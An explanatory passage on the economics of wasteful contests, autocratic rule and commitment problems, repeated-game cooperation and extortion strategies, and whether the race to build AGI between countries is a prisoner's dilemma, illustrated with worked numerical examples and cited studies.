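Mistakes probably explain part of the excess. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. Those given 60 to spend used 29.3 on average, while those given 40 used 21.0. This fits the idea that some people choose almost at random, since a larger budget leaves more room to overspend. But it might also mean that people spend more freely when they have more money. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits earlier analyses of the 30 experiments, which found that the excess rises with the budget at first and later falls.

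Wrong guesses about a rival's spending are a less likely explanation, because in a two-player contest for 100, a player who expects the rival to spend any amount other than 25 does best by spending less than 25.

Some people seem willing to pay just to win. After 30 rounds of another contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero. He told them they would have to pay their bids and would receive no money if they won. More than 40% still bid more than zero, and these people had tended to bid more than the others in the earlier rounds. However, some may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected it, and people who misunderstood the first contest may also have misunderstood the second.

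If the pleasure of winning alone caused the median excess, each player in a two-player contest for 100 would have to value winning at 72 on top of the prize. Each would then expect a payoff of 43 by their own valuation, but only 7 in material terms. Players may also care about rank. Mago and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta reviews, classified 67% of their participants as status-seekers who wanted to earn more than their rivals.

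The laboratory results may not carry over to politics or business. Tullock pointed to cases where spending was well below the rent at stake. Dickson (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, proposes that contestants spend more than predicted if they value the prize above its monetary worth and less if they value it below, which could explain both patterns. People can also find ways out of a contest. Sheremeta reports that two contestants who can talk usually agree to spend close to nothing, and that others often settle the contest with a coin toss, even when the result isn't binding.

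### When the spending is useful

The main objection to treating contests as waste is that some of the spending produces something useful. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests that bring no benefit to outsiders. Employees who compete for a promotion do useful work, and athletes entertain spectators. Lobbying and litigation are harder to classify. They can help bring out the truth, but tobacco and fossil fuel companies have used lobbying to spread misinformation.

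Research is a clearer case of useful spending, including much of the research by competing AI developers. Suppose two firms each spend 25 competing for a patent worth 100, and every unit spent on research brings outsiders a benefit of 1.5. Outsiders gain 75, more than the 50 the firms spend, so the contest is good for society. But each firm still expects to net only 25, half of what it would get from sharing the patent without a race. The gain to society shrinks if the firms duplicate each other's work. If ten firms each spent 9 on making the same discovery, outsiders would gain only 13.5, while the firms would spend 90 in total.

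Firms can also spend more on research than is good for them jointly, even when the research raises the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 20 times the square root of total spending. The two firms together would do best to spend 100, which creates a prize of 200 and leaves them 100. In equilibrium they spend 225, which creates a prize of 300 and leaves them 75. As with the fishers on the lake, each firm ignores how its extra spending reduces the return on the other's. The additional spending is worthwhile overall only if outsiders gain more than the 25 that the firms lose.

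## Rulers whose unchecked power costs them

The winner of a contest for a territory can stop spending on the fight and start collecting taxes. Mancur Olson concluded that such a ruler would not take everything. But a ruler with unchecked power may still be poorer than one whose power has limits, because people won't invest if they expect him to seize the returns.

### Roving and stationary bandits

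In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, who defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He gets more by taking only part of what people produce, because that leaves them a reason to work. He also gains by protecting his subjects and providing public goods that raise the income he can tax.

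Roving bandits take too much from their victims, much as fishers overfish a shared lake. Suppose a territory's output is 100 × (1 − t), where t is the total share that bandits take. If ten bandits prey on it separately, each takes one eleventh of output in equilibrium. Output falls to about 9, of which the bandits get about 8 between them and the people keep less than 1. A bandit with a monopoly would take half, so output would be 50, and he and the people would get 25 each. Only the nine bandits he drove out would lose, and each of them had been getting less than 1.

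Olson thought most governments of large populations began this way rather than by agreement. Peace is a public good, and by his earlier argument about group size, a band of 50 or 100 people could provide it voluntarily but a society of a million could not.

### How much a ruler takes

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a model. With the same rule for output, a ruler whose only income is tax collects 100 × t × (1 − t) at tax rate t. He chooses 50%, which brings in 25 and halves output. At 60% he would collect only 24.

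Now suppose a ruling group also earns a share F of all private income. Its total income is

100 × (1 − t) × [F + (1 − F) × t]

The part in square brackets is the group's share of output, made up of what it earns and what it takes from everyone else. The best tax rate for the group is

t = (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F)

| Share of private income the rulers earn (F) | Tax rate | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
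|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The rulers' share of private income, F, affects how much they tax. Suppose they cut the tax rate from 50% to 49%. Revenue hardly changes, so a ruler whose only income is tax revenue gains nothing. But output rises from 50 to 51, and a group that earns a quarter of private income gets about 0.25 more after tax. Olson called a large stake in a society's total income an encompassing interest. Rulers with a larger stake bear more of the damage their taxes do. A group that earns half of private income doesn't tax the others at all, even though it cares no more about them than the autocrat does.

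The rulers' stake also affects how much they spend on public goods. A ruler who gets half of any extra output will pay for a road only if it raises output by at least twice its cost. In an example where output depends on both public goods and the tax rate, McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, compared an autocrat with a society that taxes itself only to pay for public goods.

| | Autocrat | Society that taxes only for public goods |
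|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 50% | 25% |
| Spending on public goods | 64 | 144 |
| Output | 256 | 576 |
| Ruler's consumption | 64 | – |
| Citizens' consumption | 128 | 432 |

The autocrat gains 64 and the citizens lose 304. In this example, McGuire's equations imply that a ruling group with only a third of private income would choose the same 25% tax as the society without an autocrat, and would spend all the revenue on public goods.

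The autocrat does suffer if other people can also take from his subjects. McGuire considered tax collectors who keep as much for themselves as they hand over. The autocrat then does best by cutting his own rate to 25%, and he ends up with 16 instead of 64. The collectors get 32, so he and they together have less than he had alone. The citizens' consumption falls from 128 to 64. The officials who each charged for a shop permit lost income for the same reason.

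Democracies don't always have encompassing rulers, meaning rulers with a large stake in the whole society's income. Olson noted that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. Such a group gains from redistribution to its members until the cost to society is at least a hundred times the amount they receive.

The prediction that autocrats spend less on public goods also depends on the model's assumptions. McGuire and Olson held the amount of labour fixed. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, let people choose how much to work and found that an autocrat may invest more than a less greedy government would. His heavy taxes can shrink the tax base so much that he spends more on public goods to make up some of the loss.

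A more basic objection is that many rulers don't try to maximise their income. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that Olson's profit-maximising bandit described Stalin or Mao well. Olson thought that autocrats harmed society mostly through their desire for military power, prestige and territory. A conqueror needs revenue too, so these aims don't necessarily undermine the model, but they do if the ruler is willing to destroy output to make himself safer or more feared.

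### Promises that nobody believes

So far, the ruler has announced a tax rate and kept to it. An autocrat may be unable to make such a promise credible.

Suppose a subject could invest 10 to make something worth 30. If the ruler could commit to taking only 10, the subject would invest and each would come out 10 ahead. But a ruler who can take all 30, like the landlord who could take a tenant's whole harvest, can't make that promise believable. The subject doesn't invest, and the ruler gets nothing.

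Now suppose a court can stop the ruler from taking more than 19. The subject still gains 1 by investing, so losing the power to take the remaining 11 raises the ruler's income from 0 to 19.

People may invest even if they don't completely trust the ruler. If a subject thinks the ruler will take 10 with probability q and everything otherwise, the expected gain from investing is 20q − 10, so the subject invests if q is above 50%. But even an autocrat with good intentions may struggle to inspire that much confidence, because he could die or lose power and his successor might take everything. Olson argued that this risk gives subjects a sincere reason to wish the king a long life. It also helps explain why many societies accepted hereditary rule, even though the king's son was almost certainly not the most talented candidate.

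### England after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that limits on royal power strengthened the English state's finances. The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of his debt. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, Parliament controlled taxation and the courts became more independent, so lenders had better reason to expect repayment. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

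Other economic historians have questioned this evidence. Gregory Clark (1996) studied returns on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800. He found no sign that the revolution had made private property safer, and concluded that property had been secure long before. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution and moved largely with wars.

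Clark's findings concern private property, so they don't refute North and Weingast's account of government borrowing. Lenders may also have needed time to trust the new arrangements. But if interest rates took forty years to settle, the revolution's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in those years, including better tax collection and a more developed financial market. The growth in debt is stronger evidence than interest rates that lenders trusted the state more, though the government also wanted to borrow more because of the war with France.

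Even if North and Weingast are right, England is not an example of a ruler who accepted limits because they would make him richer. James II lost his throne, and William III and later monarchs got the benefits. Olson attributed the settlement to a stalemate. No group could defeat all the others, so each preferred independent courts and a Parliament that included its rivals to the risk that one of them would take complete control.

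### Why nobody can buy out the ruler

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2003) argued that people can't pay a ruler to accept limits on power, even when those limits would create great wealth, because no outside authority can enforce a promise made by whoever controls the state. A political version of the Coase theorem would predict that society ends up with the efficient policy whoever holds power, because the people who would gain from a better policy could compensate those who would lose.

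Consider the ruler who taxes at 50%, leaving himself and his subjects with 25 each. Suppose the subjects could instead pay him a fixed 40 a year, however much they produced. They would keep everything they earned above 40, so they would have no reason to hold back. Output would be 100, and they would keep 60. The current outcome is Pareto-dominated by this deal, but there are problems with both of the obvious ways to arrange it:

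- **The ruler keeps his power.** He can collect the 40 and then tax what is left. His subjects expect this and don't produce the extra output.
- **The ruler gives up his power for a pension of 40.** His former subjects can stop paying once he can no longer force them to.

This is the commitment problem that a rising state faces when it promises to remain moderate after it becomes strong.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested the argument in a laboratory. Groups did better when their players had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when some players could commit more easily than others, and when they had to redistribute political power before they could benefit. The experiment supports the theory's account of incentives, but its players risked much less than a ruler who gives up control of an army.

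### Blocking innovation

A ruler may block new technology or institutions that would increase his own tax revenue, because they can also help his rivals by weakening the advantages that keep him in power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2006) calls this the political replacement effect.

Suppose a ruler who stays in power receives 50 without a new technology and 70 with it. If he loses power, he receives nothing. The table shows three rulers who face different risks.

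| Ruler's position | Chance of losing power without the technology | Chance with it | Expected income without it | Expected income with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1% | 3% | 49.5 | 67.9 | allows it |
| Threatened | 10% | 40% | 45 | 42 | blocks it |
| Facing strong competition | 50% | 60% | 25 | 28 | allows it |

This matches Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites are most likely to block change when they face limited competition but the change threatens their position. Secure elites have little to fear from innovation, and elites with strong competitors can't protect themselves by blocking it.

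The threatened ruler in the table would accept the technology if allowing it guaranteed him a pension of 10 should he lose power. His expected income with the technology would then be 46, compared with 45 if he blocked it and got no pension. But his successor would have no reason to pay the pension.

Acemoglu and Robinson used their model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it. They quoted Francis I of Austria, who rejected a proposed railway because he feared it would bring revolution. They also argued that foreign threats can make elites more willing to modernise, since a backward state may lose a war. These cases fit the model, but they are too few to show that elites' fear of being replaced mattered more than other differences between the countries.

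### Loyal or competent staff

Dictators face a trade-off between competence and loyalty when they appoint ministers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator whose adviser may betray him in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A competent adviser is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots are likely to succeed. Dictators, especially weak ones, may therefore choose someone mediocre but loyal.

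Suppose a competent minister would bring a dictator an income of 80, with a 30% chance of betraying him. A mediocre minister would bring 60, with a 5% chance of betrayal. If betrayal leaves the dictator with nothing, he expects 56 from the competent minister and 57 from the mediocre one, so he chooses the mediocre one. If he were more secure, and the risks were 5% and 1%, he would expect 76 and about 59, and would choose the competent one.

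Safer ways to leave office would have a similar effect. Suppose the risks were still 30% and 5%, but a leader who lost power could keep an income of 40. The competent minister would then be worth 68 to the leader and the mediocre one 59. An elected leader who can retire safely has less to fear from talented colleagues than a dictator who might be killed.

### Democracy and growth

If unchecked rulers discourage investment and block innovation, countries should grow faster when they become democratic. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2019) tested this with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They classified each country as democratic or not in each year and compared how income changed after countries became democratic or stopped being democratic.

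Countries often become democratic after an economic downturn, so a recovery that would have happened anyway could look like a benefit of democracy. The researchers therefore adjusted for each country's income in the preceding years. They also adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, which would be about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year if the gain took 25 years.

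They also used waves of democratisation within regions, because a country is more likely to become democratic when its neighbours do, whatever the state of its own economy. This method gave similar results, though neighbouring countries may share economic changes as well as political ones. The gains appeared to come from more investment, more schooling and better health.

The study gives good evidence that autocracy makes countries poorer on average, but it doesn't isolate the effect of limits on rulers, because democracies also have elections and civil liberties that could contribute. It also doesn't measure the effect on rulers' own incomes. A dictator who takes a fifth of national income can be much richer than an elected president in an economy that is 20% larger.

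Averages also have exceptions. Olson accepted that a poor country could grow very quickly under a dictator with unusually good policies, but he thought such growth would last for only one or two dictators. China's economy has grown rapidly under several leaders since the late 1970s, so this limit doesn't always hold.

### When unchecked power pays

Olson called autocracy "a most profitable occupation", and he is right in many of these examples. The ruler who taxes at 50% gets 25, whereas he would get nothing without the power to tax. His subjects lose 75, so he is like a monopolist who gains from a high price even though customers lose more. He would do better with a fixed payment of 40, but if nobody can enforce that deal, it is wrong to say that his power makes him poorer.

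A ruler with income from oil or minerals has even less reason to care whether his subjects prosper. If a subject refuses to invest 10 because the ruler can't be trusted, the ruler may lose 10 in tax. That loss matters a great deal if he has no other income, but hardly at all if an oil field brings him 1,000.

Resource income also makes losing power more costly. Without oil, the ruler who faces strong competition allows the new technology, because it raises his expected income from 25 to 28. If he also receives 50 from an oil field while he rules, his expected income is 50 without the technology and 48 with it, so he blocks it. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly found that elites are more likely to block development when they have more to lose.

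A ruler who expects to lose power soon can profit from outright theft. According to Olson, a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the tax it will bring him during the rest of his rule. An autocrat who has no reason to care about the future therefore behaves like a roving bandit. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 12 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay for ten years would collect 120, so he leaves the mill alone. One who expects to stay for five years would collect only 60, so he does better by seizing it. The owner and later rulers bear the loss.

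Rulers would also lose less from their subjects' distrust if machines could do their subjects' work. But Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) point out in *Automation and Repression* that automation can increase inequality and with it the risk of revolt. In their model, a state that represents the owners of capital may limit automation for that reason, or use redistribution or repression to allow more of it.

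## Repeated play, retaliation and extortion

Players in a prisoner's dilemma who expect to meet again have something to lose, like a ruler who expects to stay in power. Each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects, and this can be enough to make both cooperate. But a player can also use such threats to demand more than an equal share.

### When retaliation is enough

Suppose Ann and Ben play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again and again, with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If δ is the discount factor, or the weight on the next round's payoff, Ann's choices are worth:

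- **Always cooperating:** 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- **Defecting now:** 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game will go on. If Ann cares about the future as much as the present but thinks each round has a 60% chance of being the last, her discount factor is 0.4 and she defects.

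Tit for tat, a milder form of retaliation, requires more patience to sustain cooperation. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who defects once against it and then cooperates again gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so cooperation holds only if δ is at least 2/3.

### The folk theorem

Cooperation is only one of many equilibria in a repeated game. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than they could secure if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved versions of this theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Ann and Ben can each secure 1 by always defecting, so any feasible pair of average payoffs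 that are both above 1 qualifies.

Some of these equilibria are very unequal. For example, Ann and Ben might both cooperate in odd rounds and only Ben in even ones, with permanent mutual defection if either breaks the pattern. Ann averages 4 per round and Ben 1.5, but neither gains by deviating if the discount factor is at least 0.85. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

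Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declined to low levels as people gained experience when it could not be an equilibrium. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), found that people were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

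### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and then a second with 63. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has, but it won because it did well on average across all its matches. Axelrod concluded that successful programs were never the first to defect, retaliated when provoked, forgave afterwards, did not try to outdo their opponents and were simple.

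Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but partly luck. The entrants also made it easier for tit for tat to win, because many knew about its first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of moves.

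Tit for tat did less well in other settings. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, most of the top places went to computer-trained strategies, which seemed to exploit weaker opponents. None of the original 63 programs finished above 16th. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

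Mistakes are a particular problem for tit for tat. If two players use it and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each until another mistake, which may leave both defecting. Over a very long game they average only 2.25 each, however rare the mistakes are. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original tournament a 1% chance of being reversed, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. This test is somewhat unfair to the original programs, whose designers might have made them more forgiving if they had expected mistakes.

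A patient player can forgive up to a third of defections at random without making defection profitable. An opponent who defects once gains 2 but has at least a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, which is an expected loss of at least 2.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Forgiveness is harder when players can't see what the others did. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price might mean that a rival has cheated or that demand is weak.

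In Green and Porter's model of collusion, firms choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return for a fixed time to the output they would choose without an agreement. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to produce more than agreed.

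The same problem can arise for Ann and Ben. Suppose they can't see each other's choices, and luck affects what they earn, so the earnings of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now averages. After each round both see a signal, which is bad 10% of the time if both cooperated and 60% of the time if one defected. They respond to a bad signal by defecting for a set number of rounds.

A player who defects gains 2 but raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment must last at least four rounds to deter defection. Even if neither player ever defects, an average of ten rounds of cooperation is followed by four rounds of punishment, so each player averages (10 × 3 + 4 × 1)/14 = 2.43 per round, 0.57 less than under constant cooperation.

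The loss disappears if players detect cheating quickly and reliably. Green and Porter give the example of firms that divide a market by region and would immediately notice a rival selling in their territory. The threat of retaliation then deters cheating, so nobody has to carry it out. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that patient players can also avoid the loss with imperfect signals, if the signals help distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The players can then punish the likely cheat instead of everyone.

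In Green and Porter's case, cooperation is good for the firms but not for their customers, who pay less during a price war.

### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can use the repeated game to enforce an unfair division. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Ann can choose a strategy that guarantees

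Ann's average payoff − 1 = χ × (Ben's average payoff − 1)

whatever Ben does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, Ann's surplus over mutual defection is always three times Ben's.

Ann needs to remember only the previous round. To enforce a factor of 3, she can cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that Ann cooperates |
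|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson called such strategies "zero-determinant" because they make a determinant in the formula for the players' payoffs equal to zero, which fixes the relationship between the payoffs. The next table shows what happens over a long game.

| How often Ben cooperates | Ann's average payoff | Ben's average payoff |
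|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Ben does best by always cooperating, although Ann then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. Compared with constant mutual cooperation, she gains 0.73 and he loses 1.09. Successful extortion therefore lowers the total payoff but leaves the extortioner better off. Ann can't demand too much, because as χ rises, Ben's best payoff falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate.

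Ben can also refuse to cooperate in the hope that Ann will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If Ben never cooperates, he loses 0.91 per round and Ann loses 2.73. Refusing makes sense if Ann might change her strategy, but if she won't, it only lowers both their payoffs.

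### Extortioners in a population

Extortion fails when both players try it. If Ann's surplus must be three times Ben's and his must be three times hers, both must be zero, so each gets 1.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied a population whose members play one another and tend to copy more successful strategies. They compared extortion with "generous" strategies, which also fix a relationship between the two payoffs but let the opponent come out ahead. For example, a generous player might ensure that their shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 is always 1.5 times the opponent's. The table shows how this strategy fares with an extortion factor of 3.

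| Player's strategy | Payoff against an extortioner | Payoff against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 1 | 1.86 |
| Generous | 1.29 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player when they meet, 1.86 to 1.29. But if one generous player joins nine extortioners, the newcomer averages 1.29 and each extortioner only 1.10, because extortioners score poorly against one another. The extortioners then have a reason to copy the newcomer.

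In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that began with extortion moved to generosity. The most robust strategies were only moderately generous. In a large population, they could fall short of the payoff from mutual cooperation by at most about twice as much as their opponent did. Extortion did well only in very small populations, where beating one opponent matters more. In a population of one extortioner and one generous player, for example, the extortioner is ahead and the generous player has a reason to switch.

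These results assume that extortioners also copy whoever is doing better. They apply less to a powerful player who never changes strategy while the opponents do.

### People facing extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested such a player in the laboratory. Sixty students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers did not tell the students that their opponent was a program or how many rounds there would be. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, a tenth of Ann and Ben's payoffs in euros.

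The strongly extortionate program kept its earnings above 10 cents at about three times the student's earnings above 10 cents, and the mildly extortionate one kept them at 1.5 times. The generous programs kept their shortfall from 30 cents at the same multiples of the student's shortfall. The last column of the table shows the theoretical predictions for a long game against someone who always cooperates.

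| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round (cents) | Predicted earnings if the student always cooperates (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 | 30 |

In this experiment, extortion left both sides worse off than generosity did. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. Their resistance to extortion also cost them money. Excluding a €10 attendance fee, they earned an average of €7.65 against strong extortion and €16.78 against strong generosity.

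Hilbe and colleagues thought that many students wanted a fair outcome and withheld cooperation as a costly punishment, much like the students who paid to punish free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. Alternatively, the students may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. This is less likely to explain the difference between the four programs, which were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. But *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) argued that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn. Its published version, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), reported the opposite result. People's resistance to extortion therefore seems to depend on the setting.

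Power also affects the result. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players could be replaced. The more powerful players earned 27.1 cents if they used extortion and 22.1 if they did not, while the partners of extortioners earned 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

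### When repetition cannot help

Retaliation deters defection only if the defector has enough to lose in later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation at a payoff of 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to Ann. If she can defect, win a prize worth more than 30 and end the game, the threat of retaliation will not stop her.

A bonus can also make extortion worthwhile when the game's payoffs alone do not. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less from the game than generous players did in a treatment without a bonus. A €10 bonus more than made up the difference. The extortioners' partners often defected in response, but this did not make the extortioners more cooperative.

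Even without a prize, a known last round can undermine cooperation, because selfish players defect in that round and, by the same backward reasoning as in the token game, in every earlier one. However, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long but finite game, a small doubt about the other players' payoffs can be enough to support cooperation for most of the game.

Patience doesn't help if defection can eliminate a rival for good, as an AI developer might hope to do by reaching AGI first. Suppose Ann gets 5 in the round when she defects. With probability q she eliminates Ben and gets 5 in every later round, and otherwise both defect forever. She cooperates only if

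δ ≥ 1/(2 × (1 − q))

If q is zero, this is the usual threshold of 0.5. If q is 25%, she needs a discount factor of at least 0.67. Once q reaches 50%, no discount factor below 1 is enough, because a patient player also cares more about the long period of dominance that victory would bring.

Slow detection weakens retaliation as well. If Ben notices Ann's defection only after k rounds, she gets 5 in each of those rounds before her payoff falls to 1, and she cooperates only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, retaliation still deters her if he notices after six rounds, but not after seven.

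## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected calls to slow AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters".

The reasoning behind such statements is roughly that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, gains a great deal, while coming second is bad. Developing at full speed, or racing, improves the chance of coming first. So if the rival holds back, racing secures first place, and if the rival races, racing is the only defence. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that both sides would rather neither raced than both did, because otherwise the game is deadlock.

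*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, accepts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, and that restraint will be harder to agree on than it was for nuclear weapons. Most critics dispute the claim that racing is best even when the rival holds back, because the country that races then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist and is exposed to it too.

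### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation (2025), models two countries that choose at the same time whether to pace or race. Pacing means developing AGI at a baseline speed, and racing means going faster and giving less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each has an even chance of winning if they choose the same speed, but a country that paces while its rival races wins with a probability x of less than 0.5. If either country races, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

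Abraham and colleagues don't estimate these quantities. The table shows one country's expected payoff if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%.

| Its own choice | Rival's choice | Before the cost of danger | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Paces | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Paces | Paces | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Races | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Paces | Races | 40 | 30 | 10 |

With a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, it is a stag hunt, because each country does best by pacing if the other paces. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

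(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the amount racing adds to a country's expected prize. Here, racing raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so racing adds 20. The report's title therefore describes only one of the model's two results.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma also depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If the loser could copy most of the winner's technology, so that B was 70 instead of 20, racing would add only 7.5 to the expected prize. Even a cost of 10 would then be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

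In this model, exactly one country builds AGI, so pacing leads to a safer AGI that each country has an even chance of owning. The model therefore can't be used to assess an agreement not to build AGI at all, and it leaves out the possibility that both countries build it a few months apart.

Another assumption matters more for the policy debate. Both countries pay the full cost if either one races, even if the careful country wins. A country that faces a racing rival therefore can't reduce the danger by slowing down, and racing is its best response however large c is. Two other assumptions, each at least as plausible, give different results:

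- **The danger depends on how the winner behaved.** Suppose the cost arises only if the country that builds AGI had raced. Racing against a racing rival still adds 20 to the expected prize, but it raises the chance of paying the cost from 75% to 100%. Racing is then worthwhile only if c is below 80.
- **Two racing countries are more dangerous than one.** Suppose the cost is 10 if one country races and 40 if both do. A country facing a racing rival gets 30 by pacing and 20 by racing, so the game is chicken. Abraham and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

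### When AGI could take many rounds

In a repeated version of the model, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until then the countries earn something from gradual progress. Suppose they earn the same whether they race or pace. Suppose also that if one country starts to race, the other does too from the next round on, so the first gets a head start of only one round. Pacing is then an equilibrium if c is larger than 20 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If c is 10, that chance must be below 50%. So even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, two countries may be able to keep a truce, provided that each would notice in time if the other sped up.

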